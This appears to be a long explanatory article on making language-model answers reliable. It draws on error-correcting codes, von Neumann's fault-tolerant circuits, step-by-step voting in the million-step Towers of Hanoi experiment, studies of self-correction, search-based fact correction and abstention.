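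Dai and colleagues tested triangulation with GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on problems from LiveCodeBench and CodeElo. When triangulation succeeded, the selected program was 16% more likely to be correct than one selected by methods such as generated tests. When the tool could also decline to choose a program, it was 7% more reliable than the strongest alternative, which accepted only programs with a sampling probability of at least 50%. Triangulation could select correct programs with a sampling probability as low as 7%.

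They also prove that, under their assumptions about how models make errors, suitable triangulation beats agreement between ordinary solutions on average, though not necessarily on every problem. In practice, the model also writes the transformed problems, so if it misreads the original, the programs may agree on solutions to the wrong problem.

Most facts don't have an inverse that could be used this way. The question "Who was born on 3 July?" has millions of right answers, so failing to name Kalai wouldn't show that the date was wrong. Even if the model did name him, it might only be repeating the same false association in reverse.

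## Can long tasks be made reliable step by step?

A long task gives a model many chances to make a mistake, and in many tasks one mistake spoils the result. Voting on finished answers is little help if no two long answers agree in full. A program can instead hold a vote after every step to remove mistakes before later steps build on them. In 2025, a small model used this method to complete more than a million steps without an error, although the researchers had put the procedure for solving the task in the prompt.

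### The exponential argument

A well-known argument says that language models cannot write long outputs reliably. If a model gets each token wrong with probability e, independently of the others, it gets all n tokens right with probability

(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is 1%, this is 37% for 100 tokens and 0.7% for 500. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces the argument to a 2023 post by the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who called such models "exponentially diverging and doomed" in its title.

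Independence matters if e is an average. An average error rate of 1% could mean that mistakes are scattered evenly over all answers, or that one answer in a hundred is entirely wrong and the other 99 are perfect. But the argument doesn't need independence if the model has at least a 1% chance of going wrong at every token even when all the earlier tokens are right. The chance that a text of n tokens is perfect is the product of the chances of getting each token right when all the earlier ones are right, so it is at most 0.99ⁿ.

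The argument also requires every error to be final and a strict definition of error. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (Majumdar, 2026), a working paper, gives a formal version in which the measure of error can suit the task. If error is measured by meaning, a paraphrase is not an error and doesn't raise the risk for later tokens. Part of the paper's result is a minimum probability of failure that approaches 100% as the text gets longer. As printed, this part assumes that the error rate per token is *at most* some value, but the conclusion follows only if the rate is *at least* that value.

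Arbuzov and colleagues reply to LeCun that most tokens carry little risk. Once a model has written "the capital of", for instance, grammar and context leave few options for many of the words that follow. They divide the n tokens into k key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, and the rest:

probability of a correct text ≈ (1 − e_key)ᵏ × (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

They cite a measurement that about 9% of tokens in natural text depend noticeably on distant context. That alone doesn't stop the exponential decline, because 9% of a longer text is still more tokens. The reply also needs the number of key tokens to grow more slowly than the text, which Arbuzov and colleagues offer as a hypothesis. Suppose a text of 1,000 tokens has 90 key tokens, the model gets each of them wrong 1% of the time, and it never gets the others wrong:

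| Growth in the number of key tokens | Correct at 1,000 tokens | Correct at 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to length | 40% | 0.01% |
| With the square root of length | 40% | 6% |
| None | 40% | 40% |

To support the last row, the paper cites a method that discards 99% of the stored context and loses less than 1.5% in accuracy. But this result concerns how much earlier text a model needs to keep, not how many decisions a long answer requires. The paper acknowledges that nobody has yet measured k and the two error rates together on one benchmark.

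They also point out that models often correct themselves partway through an answer, which the formula (1 − e)ⁿ ignores. Other evidence suggests that models can't be relied on to recover. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) compares the correctness of each part of a long answer with the share of earlier parts that were correct. On most tasks, models, including reasoning models, did worse when more of the earlier parts were wrong. This link was weaker when models wrote code and especially strong when they computed Kronecker products, a way of combining two matrices. The pattern doesn't prove that early mistakes caused the later ones, since a hard problem could produce both.

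Both sides may be right about different tasks. A clumsy phrase need not ruin an essay, whose argument may depend on a few decisions. In a long calculation, every step may have to be right, in which case Arbuzov and colleagues' main premise fails. To finish such a task, a system has to correct errors as it goes.

### Reliable circuits from unreliable gates

Engineers faced this problem earlier when designing computers. Shannon's encoder starts with the message, but a computer has to work out its result, and the parts that check the result can also fail. A long task is therefore more like computing with unreliable parts than like sending a message.

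In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1952) imagined a network of gates, each computing a simple function of its inputs and giving the wrong output with probability ε. Without correction, errors build up until the output is worthless. If a loop of such gates stores one bit and ε is 1%, the bit has only a 57% chance of being right after 100 cycles, not much better than a coin toss.

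Von Neumann's first remedy was to run three copies of the network and feed their outputs into a gate that takes the majority. If each copy is wrong with probability η, independently of the others, the result is wrong with probability

η\* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

The last bracket is the failure rate of the threefold repetition code, and the rest of the formula allows for mistakes by the majority gate. With ε at 1%, one round of voting lowers an error rate of 10% to 3.7%. A second round lowers it to 1.4%, and further rounds bring it towards 1.03%. The error rate can't fall below 1%, because the final gate fails that often whatever its inputs. If ε is one sixth or more, voting doesn't help, and repeated rounds drive the error rate towards 50%.

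In an ordinary network, the inputs to a gate often have different correct values, so a majority vote can't protect every operation. Von Neumann therefore inserted votes between the operations. His construction works if ε is below 0.73%, but it roughly triples the number of gates with each additional layer. Correcting a 20-layer network this way would take about 3.5 billion gates, and he called the procedure impractical.

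His second design, multiplexing, carries each bit on a bundle of many wires. In one version, a bundle counts as 1 if at least 93% of its wires carry a 1, and as 0 if at most 7% do. Anything in between is a malfunction. Each operation on the bundles spreads some errors, so a restoring stage follows it. This stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes, and sets each wire to the majority value in its group. If the majority gates work, a bundle with 1s on 90% of its wires comes out with 1s on about 97%. If ε is below about 1%, a large enough bundle makes malfunction as unlikely as the designer wishes, because the result no longer depends on one final gate.

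The restoring stage moves the bundle towards whichever value most of the wires already carry. It has no access to the right answer, so it preserves a correct result only if it acts while most of the wires are still correct.

### Could a better code replace the copies?

The Hamming code protects transmitted data with fewer added bits than repetition. In 1958, Peter Elias asked whether codes could reduce redundancy as much in computation. He considered noisy gates that combine encoded inputs one position at a time.

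This works for exclusive or (XOR), which outputs 1 when its two inputs differ. In the (7, 4) Hamming code, 1000 becomes 1000101 and 0100 becomes 0100110. XOR at each position gives 1100011, which is the codeword for 1100, the XOR of 1000 and 0100. The encoded computation uses seven noisy gates instead of four, and the decoder can repair the output if any one of them fails.

AND outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1. Applied to the same two codewords, it gives 0000100. The right result is 0000, whose codeword is 0000000, so the output contains an error even though every gate worked. The decoder could correct this one error, but if any of the other six gates also failed, it would return the wrong result.

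Elias found that for AND, OR and similar operations, this kind of coding is essentially no better than repetition, and Shmuel Winograd extended the result in 1962. General logic needs such operations because XOR gates and inverters alone cannot compute AND. A code for sending data can ignore what the data mean, but a code for computing must ensure that the data are still validly encoded after the operation.

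Redesigning the whole network can reduce the number of extra gates needed. Pippenger (1986) reports in *Reliable Computation in the Presence of Noise* that a task that takes L perfect gates never needs more than about L log L noisy ones, if the noise is low enough. Some functions do require the factor of log L, but Pippenger proved that a constant factor is enough for almost all functions.

### A million steps

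*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied step-by-step voting to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as needed, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 2²⁰ − 1 = 1,048,575 moves. When asked to write out a whole solution, leading models of the time usually succeeded with up to five or six disks and almost always failed with more. A model that gets one move in a thousand wrong would have about one chance in 10⁴⁵⁶ of finishing the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

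The MAKER system makes a separate request to the model for every move. Each prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a procedure for choosing the next move, but not the rest of the history. The procedure is to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the previous move didn't involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that doesn't involve it. The model replies with its move and the new position, and the program puts both in the next prompt.

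For each move, the program collects answers until one leads every other by k votes. Meyerson and colleagues set k to 3 and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't reason at length before answering. They sampled the first answer at temperature 0 and the rest at 0.1. They discarded any answer that was in the wrong format or longer than 750 tokens, without trying to repair it, because these were often signs of confused reasoning. Answers of up to about 700 tokens were wrong about 0.1% of the time, while longer ones were wrong about 10% of the time.

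The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. It needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million requests in total, and the extra votes on disputed moves added few requests. Among the commercial models that Meyerson and colleagues tested, o3-mini made the fewest errors per move, but GPT-4.1 mini had by far the lowest projected cost. They estimate that choosing GPT-4.1 mini saved thousands of dollars.

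### How large a lead is enough?

Suppose only two answers compete, and each vote goes to the right one with probability p. Consider any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer ahead by k. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is pʷ⁺ᵏ(1 − p)ʷ. Reversing every vote produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins, with probability pʷ(1 − p)ʷ⁺ᵏ. The first is (p/(1 − p))ᵏ times as probable as the second, whatever w is. Every way for the right answer to win has such a counterpart, so the overall odds in its favour are also (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1, which gives

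probability that the right answer wins = 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

With p = 0.9 and k = 3, the odds are 9³ = 729 to 1, the same as for a unanimous vote of three in the repetition code on a channel with a 10% error rate. With p = 0.999 and the same k, the odds are nearly a billion to 1.

A task of s steps succeeds if the right answer wins every vote, so its success rate is the probability above raised to the power s. When errors are rare, the expected number of wrong decisions is about s × ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ. To keep this number fixed as the task gets longer, k has to grow in proportion to the logarithm of s. For a 95% chance of a perfect run, the required leads are:

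| Chance that one answer is right | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps | 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 99% | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 90% | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 60% | 25 | 42 | 59 |

For a million steps, the average number of votes per step is about k/(2p − 1), which is 3 in the first row and 210 in the last. The total number of requests therefore grows like s log s, as in the theory of noisy circuits. As in those circuits, voting restores the correct state before the next operation. But MAKER counts its votes with ordinary software, which hardly ever fails, so it avoids the limit that von Neumann's final gate imposed.

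Meyerson and colleagues also calculate what happens if each request covers m moves. Two answers count as the same only if they agree on every move, and the cost contains a factor of 1/pᵐ⁻¹. At p = 0.999, this factor is only 1.1 for blocks of 100 moves but about 22,000 for blocks of 10,000. By their formula, blocks of 100 would cost slightly less than single moves, because with fewer rounds of voting, a lead of 2 would be enough in each. The calculation assumes that the error rate per move stays the same in longer outputs, which is doubtful. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) attributes errors on repetitive tasks to imprecise attention (the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier text) when the context contains many similar tokens. A list of thousands of disk moves is such a context, and requesting one move at a time avoids it.

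### When the errors are not independent

The formula assumes that p is the same at every step. If the error rate were always one in a thousand, the first two votes should both be wrong on only one or two of the million moves. When Meyerson and colleagues accepted long answers and repaired bad formatting, they counted many more such cases, so some positions were unusually hard for the model. Discarding such answers instead removed some of these shared errors. In an earlier check, the model was run twice on the same 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and no move went wrong both times. With about ten errors expected in each run, that sample was too small to reveal a few hard positions in a million.

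Move 10,241 took 18 votes. One peg held disks 14, 11, 10 and so on down to 2, listed from bottom to top. In two published wrong answers, the model treated 14, the first number in the list, as the top disk instead of 2, and moved disk 13 onto it. One answer wrote 13 at the beginning of the list and the other wrote it at the end. Because a vote covers both the move and the new position, these counted as different answers, which split the votes for the same mistake. The right answer eventually won, and its lead kept growing with extra samples.

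If the mistake had been the model's most likely output at that position, more votes would have made it more likely to win. With p at 40%, the right answer wins 23% of the time when k is 3 and less than 2% of the time when k is 10. One such mistake would have ruined the run. Meyerson and colleagues suggest rewording the prompt between votes, which might help if the particular wording causes the mistake.

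### What the method depends on

Each move in the experiment had one right answer that followed from the prompt, so the program could count matching answers. The model's error rate was about one in a thousand. The researchers supplied the procedure, which is the part of the puzzle that takes insight. Meyerson and colleagues accept that a short conventional program can also solve the Towers of Hanoi. They chose the puzzle to test whether a model can carry out instructions over a very long task, and the result is strong evidence on that question, but it is not evidence that the model could have planned the task.

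A smaller experiment in the same paper relaxes the last condition. Agents based on GPT-4.1 mini multiplied two five-digit or two six-digit numbers, choosing for themselves how to split each problem into simpler ones. They voted on the split as well as on the answers. With more votes, the system reached a perfect score on five-digit numbers and 95% on six-digit ones. But multiplication has one right answer and well-known ways to split it up, which many practical tasks lack.

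*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik, 2026) extends the theory to tasks whose parts constrain one another, such as the steps of a proof. In their model, some agents judge single steps and others check whether several steps fit together. If a check on three steps passes, all three are right. If it fails and two of the steps are known to be right, the third must be wrong. One verdict can make the next possible, much as a decoder fills in erasures one at a time. Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik prove when this process resolves nearly all the steps and when it leaves clusters that further rounds of checking cannot resolve.

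Aghazadeh and Pishro-Nik assume that an agent may fail to answer but never gives a wrong verdict, so every failure is an erasure. The assumption is reasonable for a proof checker that sometimes runs out of time. It excludes confident false statements and errors that several agents share, and they leave both to future work.

A birthday that a model hasn't learned meets none of the conditions of the million-step experiment. There is one right date, but it doesn't follow from the prompt, and the model gives it only by luck. No procedure leads from a name to a birthday. Splitting the question into month and day produces two smaller guesses, and a vote on each would pick the month and day the model guesses most often.

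## Can a model check its own answers, or does it need outside evidence?

A model's review of its own answer can't contain more information about a fact than the weights and the prompt do. This follows from the data-processing inequality. Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday, gets a date, and tells the model to check it. The program computes the date from the weights and the prompt, then computes the review from the weights, the prompt and the date. The prompt gives only a name, and any random choice of tokens has nothing to do with the birthday. The true date can therefore influence the answer and the review only through the weights:

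information about the birthday in the answer and review together ≤ information about it in the weights

For a birthday missing from the training text, the right-hand side is zero. If the model reviews its answer and changes 3 July to 15 June, the new date is no more likely to be right than the old one.

The limit depends on the model's weights, because a review uses them again and may bring out a fact that the first answer missed. A program that saw only the first answer could add no information to it. The inequality also doesn't prevent a model from checking a calculation. The question "What is 17 × 24?" determines the answer, 408, so a model that gets it wrong has all the information it needs and only has to calculate better.

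*The Verification Tax* (2026) proves that a judge, human or machine, who sees questions and a model's answers but not the correct answers can't reliably estimate how far the model's confidence departs from its accuracy. In the worst case, the judge's estimate is off by at least one half on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model could give the same answers with the same confidence in two worlds where different answers are true, and the judge would have no way to tell which world it was in. The paper also finds that models tend to be more confident when they are right, so confidence can help to pick out weak answers even though it doesn't show how often the model is wrong.

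### Stored facts that the first answer misses

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, measured how often models fail to produce facts they have stored. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article text leading up to it, and as known only if the model could also answer four questions about it, two of which reversed the relation. For example, a model may name the club where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club.

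GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but failed to give 26% to 34% of the facts when they answered directly. Models trained to reason before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts they had missed, compared with only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. We would expect this difference from the inequality. The figure for unstored facts can be above zero because a model may infer or guess the answer, or because the test for storage may have missed some facts.

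These models reasoned before answering rather than reviewing a finished answer, but both procedures use more computation with the same weights. The facts also came from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in training, so the models probably store a much smaller share of strangers' birthdays.

Calderon and colleagues also found that models could often recognize an answer they couldn't produce. Reversed questions were harder than direct ones when the model had to write the answer, but generally no harder when it could choose from a list. So a model that fails to name Oasis may still be able to confirm the name, which gives self-checking some chance of working.

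Extra text can help a model recall a fact even if the text is meaningless. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the words "Let me think." repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of hard factual questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% when the model answered without reasoning. The repeated words contain no information about the questions, so the improvement must come from the extra computation.

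Recalling related facts helped more. For example, the model could not name the tenth king of Nepal directly, but succeeded when Gekhman and colleagues gave it the list of the first nine from its own earlier reasoning. However, the recalled facts can be false. On the same set of questions, 41.4% of answers were right when every fact in the reasoning was true, compared with 26.4% when at least one was false. Hard questions may cause both false facts and wrong answers, but a gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

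Gekhman and colleagues calculate that keeping only attempts whose recalled facts were all true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. But they identified the false facts by web search, so this gain depends on outside evidence.

Some facts stored in a model are very hard to elicit. In *Inside-Out* (2025), researchers trained a simple classifier to score answers using a model's internal computations. For 9% of the questions, the classifier scored the right answer above every wrong candidate, even though the model never wrote the right answer in 1,000 attempts.

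### When checking is easier than answering

Self-review works best on problems whose answers are easy to check. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* using the satisfiability problem (SAT). A SAT problem gives a list of conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", and the solver must set each variable to true or false so that all the conditions hold. Finding a solution can take a very long search, but checking one only requires going through the list.

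The researchers asked five models to answer, then to reconsider without any outside help. On SAT, the second attempt removed between 46% and 100% of each model's errors and spoiled very few right answers. The results for DeepSeek V3.1 show how much this depends on the task:

| Task | Right at first | Right after review | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT | 79% | 93% | 68% | 0.5% |
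| Open-ended reasoning (BBEH) | 35% | 47% | 22% | 7% |
| Expert-level multiple choice (HLE) | 14% | 20% | 17% | 63% |

The review improved accuracy on all three tasks. But on the expert-level questions, the model abandoned nearly two thirds of its right answers, which looks more like guessing again than checking. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 77% of its right answers on the same questions, and its small overall gain was not statistically significant.

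Stav and colleagues also had two other models rate how easy it was to check answers to each type of BBEH problem. Review tended to help more on the types rated easier to check, and it made little difference or did harm on tasks such as recommending films. The study didn't compare a second attempt with other uses of the same computation, such as voting, so it doesn't show that review is the best use of it.

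### Why repeated review reaches a ceiling

A review can repair wrong answers and spoil right ones, so the net effect depends on how many of each there are at the start. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, turn this into a formula for repeated reviews. Let k be the share of right answers that a review keeps, r the share of wrong answers that it repairs, and aₜ the accuracy after t reviews. Then

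aₜ = k aₜ₋₁ + r(1 − aₜ₋₁)

Accuracy stops changing when the review spoils as many answers as it repairs. If a is the accuracy at that point, then a(1 − k) = (1 − a)r, which gives

a = r/(1 − k + r)

Each review multiplies the distance between the model's accuracy and this value by k − r, so the final accuracy doesn't depend on how good the first answers were. The value is an upper bound, as Yang and colleagues call it, only for a model that starts below it. A model that starts above it gets worse with every review.

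*When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) reports counts for two models that we can use in the formula. Llama-3.1-8B at first answered 230 of 1,319 grade-school word problems correctly. After one review without outside help, it kept 186 of those correct answers and repaired 381 of the 1,089 wrong ones. So k is 186/230, or 81%, and r is 381/1,089, or 35%. The ceiling is 0.35/(0.19 + 0.35), or about 65%.

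Llama-3.1-70B answered 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. It also repaired 35% of its errors and kept 95% of its right answers, but it started from a much higher accuracy:

| Reviews | Llama-3.1-8B, word problems | Llama-3.1-70B, yes-or-no questions |
|---|---|---|
| None (measured) | 17.4% | 89.3% |
| 1 (measured) | 43.0% | 88.2% |
| 2 (predicted) | 54.7% | 87.5% |
| 3 (predicted) | 60.1% | 87.1% |
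| No limit (predicted) | 64.6% | 86.5% |

The larger model corrected 122 wrong answers and spoiled 159 right ones. It kept a larger share of its right answers than the smaller model did, but it started with so many that the 5% it lost outnumbered its corrections. The smaller model's first result is also suspiciously low. Its predecessor, Llama-3-8B, got 77% of single answers right on the same test in the data that Bay and Yearick used for voting. Much of the smaller model's gain may therefore come from having a second chance after an unusually poor first attempt.

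Yang and colleagues tested the theory with eight models on eight sets of questions. They estimated k and r from one review and used them to predict accuracy over five reviews. The predictions closely matched the results. The theory assumes that k and r stay the same across reviews, which can fail if some errors are harder to repair than others. Suppose that, of 100 wrong answers, half have a 70% chance of being repaired and the other half can't be repaired. The first review repairs about 35 of them, but the second repairs only about 10 of the remaining 65.

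If the model never abandons a right answer, k is 1 and the ceiling is 100%. Yang and colleagues confirmed this by giving models a perfect verifier, which identifies right answers and stops the model from revising them. Like a perfect reranker, the verifier supplies information that the model may lack. Without a verifier, a model that guesses a new birthday at random in each review has r = 1/365 and k = 1/365, so the ceiling is also 1/365.

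### Mixed results from self-correction

Zhang's full study covers 29 open models and three kinds of question. Asking a model to review its answer lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on the yes-or-no questions, 10 of 28 on the word problems, and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also tried five ways of asking for a review on the yes-or-no questions, and all five lowered average accuracy across the 11 models tested. A neutral request lowered it least. More forceful instructions to change the answer changed more right answers to wrong ones without correcting as many wrong ones.

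One remedy is to review only the answers that seem likely to benefit. Zhang trained programs to choose them using features of the first answer, such as the model's confidence. For Qwen2.5-7B on the yes-or-no questions, reviewing every answer lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while selective review raised it to 86.0%. In other cases the program blocked useful reviews, and Zhang describes these results as exploratory. The method also isn't purely self-correction, because training the program requires questions with known answers.

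Stronger models may be worse at repairing their remaining errors, but the data in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) are too limited to establish this. The paper reports that GPT-3.5 repaired 26.8% of its mathematical errors without feedback, while a DeepSeek model repaired 16.7%. The DeepSeek model was 94% accurate on 500 problems, so it made only about 30 errors and repaired about five.

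Tie, Yuan and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic about self-correction in *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?*. A method called Self-Refine raised several models' average accuracy on difficult science questions from 18.6% to 40.7%. However, each question has four options, so random choice would score 25%. The lower initial score suggests many first answers failed for reasons other than ignorance, such as not following the required format. Models trained to reason gained little from further correction.

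Tie and colleagues also tested a method called Reflexion with and without outside tools, including web search. On questions that require facts from more than one Wikipedia article, it raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points with tools and lowered it by 11.2 points without them. They acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair because Reflexion was designed to use tools. Kim and colleagues provide a better test because they ran their correction procedure, SERC, both with and without web search.

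### How SERC borrows from a code

SERC takes its structure from low-density parity-check codes, which the engineer Robert Gallager described in 1962. These codes use the same kind of parity checks as the Hamming code, but each check covers only a few bits of a block that may contain thousands, which limits the computation needed for decoding. The pattern of failed checks is called the syndrome. The decoder passes estimates back and forth between bits and checks, a procedure called belief propagation, until the estimates settle on a codeword or the decoder stops without finding one.

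| Low-density parity-check code | SERC |
|---|---|
| Bits | Individual claims in the model's answer |
| A check covering a few bits | A search query covering the claims in one sentence |
| Syndrome, the pattern of failed checks | Claims that the search results contradict |
| Repeated belief propagation | One round of corrections |

SERC splits the first answer into sentences and each sentence into separate claims. For each sentence, the model writes one search query that covers all of its claims. It summarizes the documents the search returns, then marks every claim as supported, contradicted or not found. SERC keeps the supported claims, uses the documents to correct the contradicted ones and deletes the rest. The model then writes a new sentence from the remaining claims.

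A correction can affect other claims in the same sentence. A model's first answer described Josh Mansour as a cricketer known for fast bowling. The search results identified him as a rugby player, so the model changed his sport and replaced the claim about bowling with one about "strong ball-carrying skills".

SERC's resemblance to an error-correcting code is fairly loose. A Hamming decoder locates an error by comparing overlapping checks. In SERC, each claim belongs to only one query, so the program compares each claim with a document instead. The redundancy comes from the web, where other people have written down the same facts, and not from the model's answer.

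### What SERC's results show

Kim and colleagues compared SERC with four other methods on short biographies, again scored with FActScore, the share of supported claims. In Chain-of-Verification (CoVe), the model writes questions about its own answer, answers them and revises the original answer. The researchers tested CoVe both without documents and with the documents that SERC used. RARR and Re-Ex also revise answers using search results, but they aren't modeled on an error-correcting code.

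For Llama-3-8B, the score was 0.598 at first and fell to 0.555 after CoVe without documents. With documents, CoVe scored 0.727, and SERC scored 0.857. The last two columns of this table are approximate, because they come from multiplying the average number of claims by the score:

| Method | Searches the web | FActScore | Claims per biography | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | No | 0.598 | 23.9 | 14.3 | 9.6 |
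| CoVe | No | 0.555 | 17.2 | 9.6 | 7.7 |
| CoVe with documents | Yes | 0.727 | 17.7 | 12.9 | 4.8 |
| Re-Ex | Yes | 0.764 | 23.5 | 18.0 | 5.6 |
| RARR | Yes | 0.800 | 23.0 | 18.4 | 4.6 |
| SERC | Yes | 0.857 | 18.5 | 15.9 | 2.7 |

Self-checking without documents removed more supported claims than unsupported ones. Adding documents to the same procedure raised the score by 0.17, which is the clearest measure of how much outside evidence helps.

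SERC left the fewest unsupported claims, but its biographies contained only 77.7% as many claims as the first answers and about 2.5 fewer supported claims than RARR's. Part of SERC's higher score may come from deleting claims that the search didn't find, including some true ones. With the larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, SERC scored 0.815, compared with 0.765 for RARR, and produced more claims than the first answer. Kim and colleagues attribute the increase to SERC replacing vague claims with more specific ones.

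These comparisons show that SERC as a whole works well, but they don't show how much the idea from coding theory contributes, because SERC also differs from the other methods in how it checks the subject of the answer, deletes claims and rewrites sentences. It uses about 39,500 tokens per biography, a third more than RARR.

Kim and colleagues also tested altered versions of SERC on 20 biographies. When they turned off the web search, correction lowered the score for Llama-3-8B from 0.683 to 0.670 and the score for Qwen2.5-14B from 0.543 to 0.537. SERC still had its code-like structure, but it could not correct the errors without documents.

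In another test, the program wrote a separate query for every claim instead of one for each sentence. This comes closest to testing the low density that SERC borrows from the codes. For Qwen2.5-14B, grouping the claims by sentence used 33% fewer tokens and made almost no difference to the score (0.815 compared with 0.813). For Llama-3-8B, grouping appeared to raise the score from 0.700 to 0.857. But the 0.857 is identical to the score in the main experiment, even though the first answers scored differently in the two experiments, so the 0.700 and 0.857 probably don't come from the same biographies. These results are good evidence that grouping saves computation, but only weak evidence that it improves accuracy.

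The model had described the ornithologist Fernando da Costa Novaes as a footballer. Without the check on the subject of the answer, SERC corrected his profession and date of birth but left part of the wrong biography in place, so the result called him "a Brazilian ornithologist and former attacking midfielder".

### Wrong or misleading evidence

A program that relies on documents can also introduce errors from them. In an invented example, a search finds the right birthday for 80% of people, the birthday of someone with the same name for 10%, and nothing for the other 10%. The model adopts any date the search finds and otherwise keeps its own answer. For people whose birthdays it never learned, accuracy rises from 0.3% to 80%. For celebrities whose birthdays it already gets right 95% of the time, accuracy falls to 89.5%, because the search replaces more right answers with wrong ones than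 the reverse. The best use of a search therefore depends on what the model already knows.

Web pages may agree because they all copied the same mistake, as can happen in training text. The model can also misread a correct document. In SERC, the same model that wrote the first answer summarizes the evidence and judges each claim. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that SERC may pass on errors and biases from the search results, but they don't measure how often this happens.

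Even relevant information can have too strong an effect on a model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Gap Correction Helps*, represent the model's error as an arrow e and the change caused by the added information as another arrow g. The new error is e + g. It is shorter than e only if

(length of g)/(2 × length of e) < cos θ

where θ is the angle between g and the direction that would exactly cancel the error. If g points in exactly that direction, cos θ is 1, and the information helps unless g is more than twice as long as e. Beyond that, the correction overshoots by more than the original error. If g is at right angles to e, the information always makes the error larger.

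The researchers tested this by giving four small models worked examples, reference texts and earlier questions as added information. Accuracy rose as the correction got stronger, then fell when it became too strong, although corrections that were too weak caused more of the failures. The models had answered every question wrongly on their own, so the experiment couldn't measure how often added information turns a right answer into a wrong one. It also didn't include deliberately false documents.

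### Tests, proof checkers and databases

Some outside checks are more reliable than a model reading search results. *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (2024) compared having a model check its own answers to reasoning and planning problems with having an exact program check them. When a check rejected an answer, the model tried again. The model did worse when it checked its own answers than when it gave a single unchecked answer. The exact program accepted every right answer, so the only remaining failures were problems the model never answered correctly in the attempts allowed.

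One of the tasks was the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. A program can easily check a proposed solution, but a language model may still check it incorrectly. The gains on SAT in 2026 suggest that newer models may be better at such checks, although the two studies used different problems.

The usual way to check a computer program is to run it on test cases, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried. If the model also writes the tests, it may build the same misunderstanding into the program and the tests.

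Proof checkers such as Lean are stricter, accepting a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic. *Grading the Graders* (2026) points out that when a model writes both the statement and the proof, the checker verifies only that the proof establishes the statement. Suppose a user wants a proof that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If the model instead writes "some even number above 2 is the sum of two primes", the checker will accept 4 = 2 + 2 as a proof. Someone still has to compare the formal statement with the original question.

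*Grading the Graders* also notes that many checks can confirm a proposed answer without showing that it is complete. If a model solves x² = 9 and answers 3, substituting 3 into the equation confirms the answer but doesn't reveal that −3 is also a solution.

Tests and proof checkers can't verify a stranger's birthday. That requires a record, such as a database of births. Looking up the date there is more reliable than asking a model to judge a web page, but the record must be correct and the program must find the right person. If two people have the same name, the user may have to supply another detail to tell them apart.

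## What does "I don't know" achieve?

A model that answers "I don't know" instead of guessing replaces an undetected error with something like an erasure. A channel that erases 10% of its bits has a capacity of 0.9 bits per use, compared with 0.53 for one that flips 10% of them, because with flipped bits the receiver must also work out which ones are wrong.

Users of a language model benefit in a similar way. Suppose one model gets 70 of 100 questions right and declines to answer the rest, while another gets the same 70 right and answers the rest wrongly. A user of the first model has 30 facts to look up, while a user of the second has to check all 100 answers.

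But a decoder can fill an erasure from the symbols that arrived, because the sender made the symbols depend on each other. The 30 birthdays a model hasn't learned can't be worked out from the 70 it has, so someone has to look them up, or a program has to run a search whenever the model abstains. A decoder is also given the exact positions of the missing symbols, whereas a model has to estimate whether its answer is right. It will sometimes abstain on a question it would have answered correctly, and sometimes give a wrong answer with confidence.

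### How many right answers does abstention cost?

A program can avoid hallucination by always answering "I don't know". The hard part is keeping the right answers.

Suppose a calibrated model faces 100 questions. It is 98% confident in its answers to 50 of them, 80% confident on 20, 60% confident on 10, and 10% confident on the last 20. If it answers only above some level of confidence, the expected results are:

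| Answers only above | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73 | 27 | 0 |
| 50% | 71 | 9 | 20 |
| 75% | 65 | 5 | 30 |
| 90% | 49 | 1 | 50 |

Declining the 20 least certain questions avoids 18 errors and gives up only two right answers. After that, abstaining gives up more right answers for each error avoided. Raising the threshold from 75% to 90% avoids four more errors but gives up 16 right answers.

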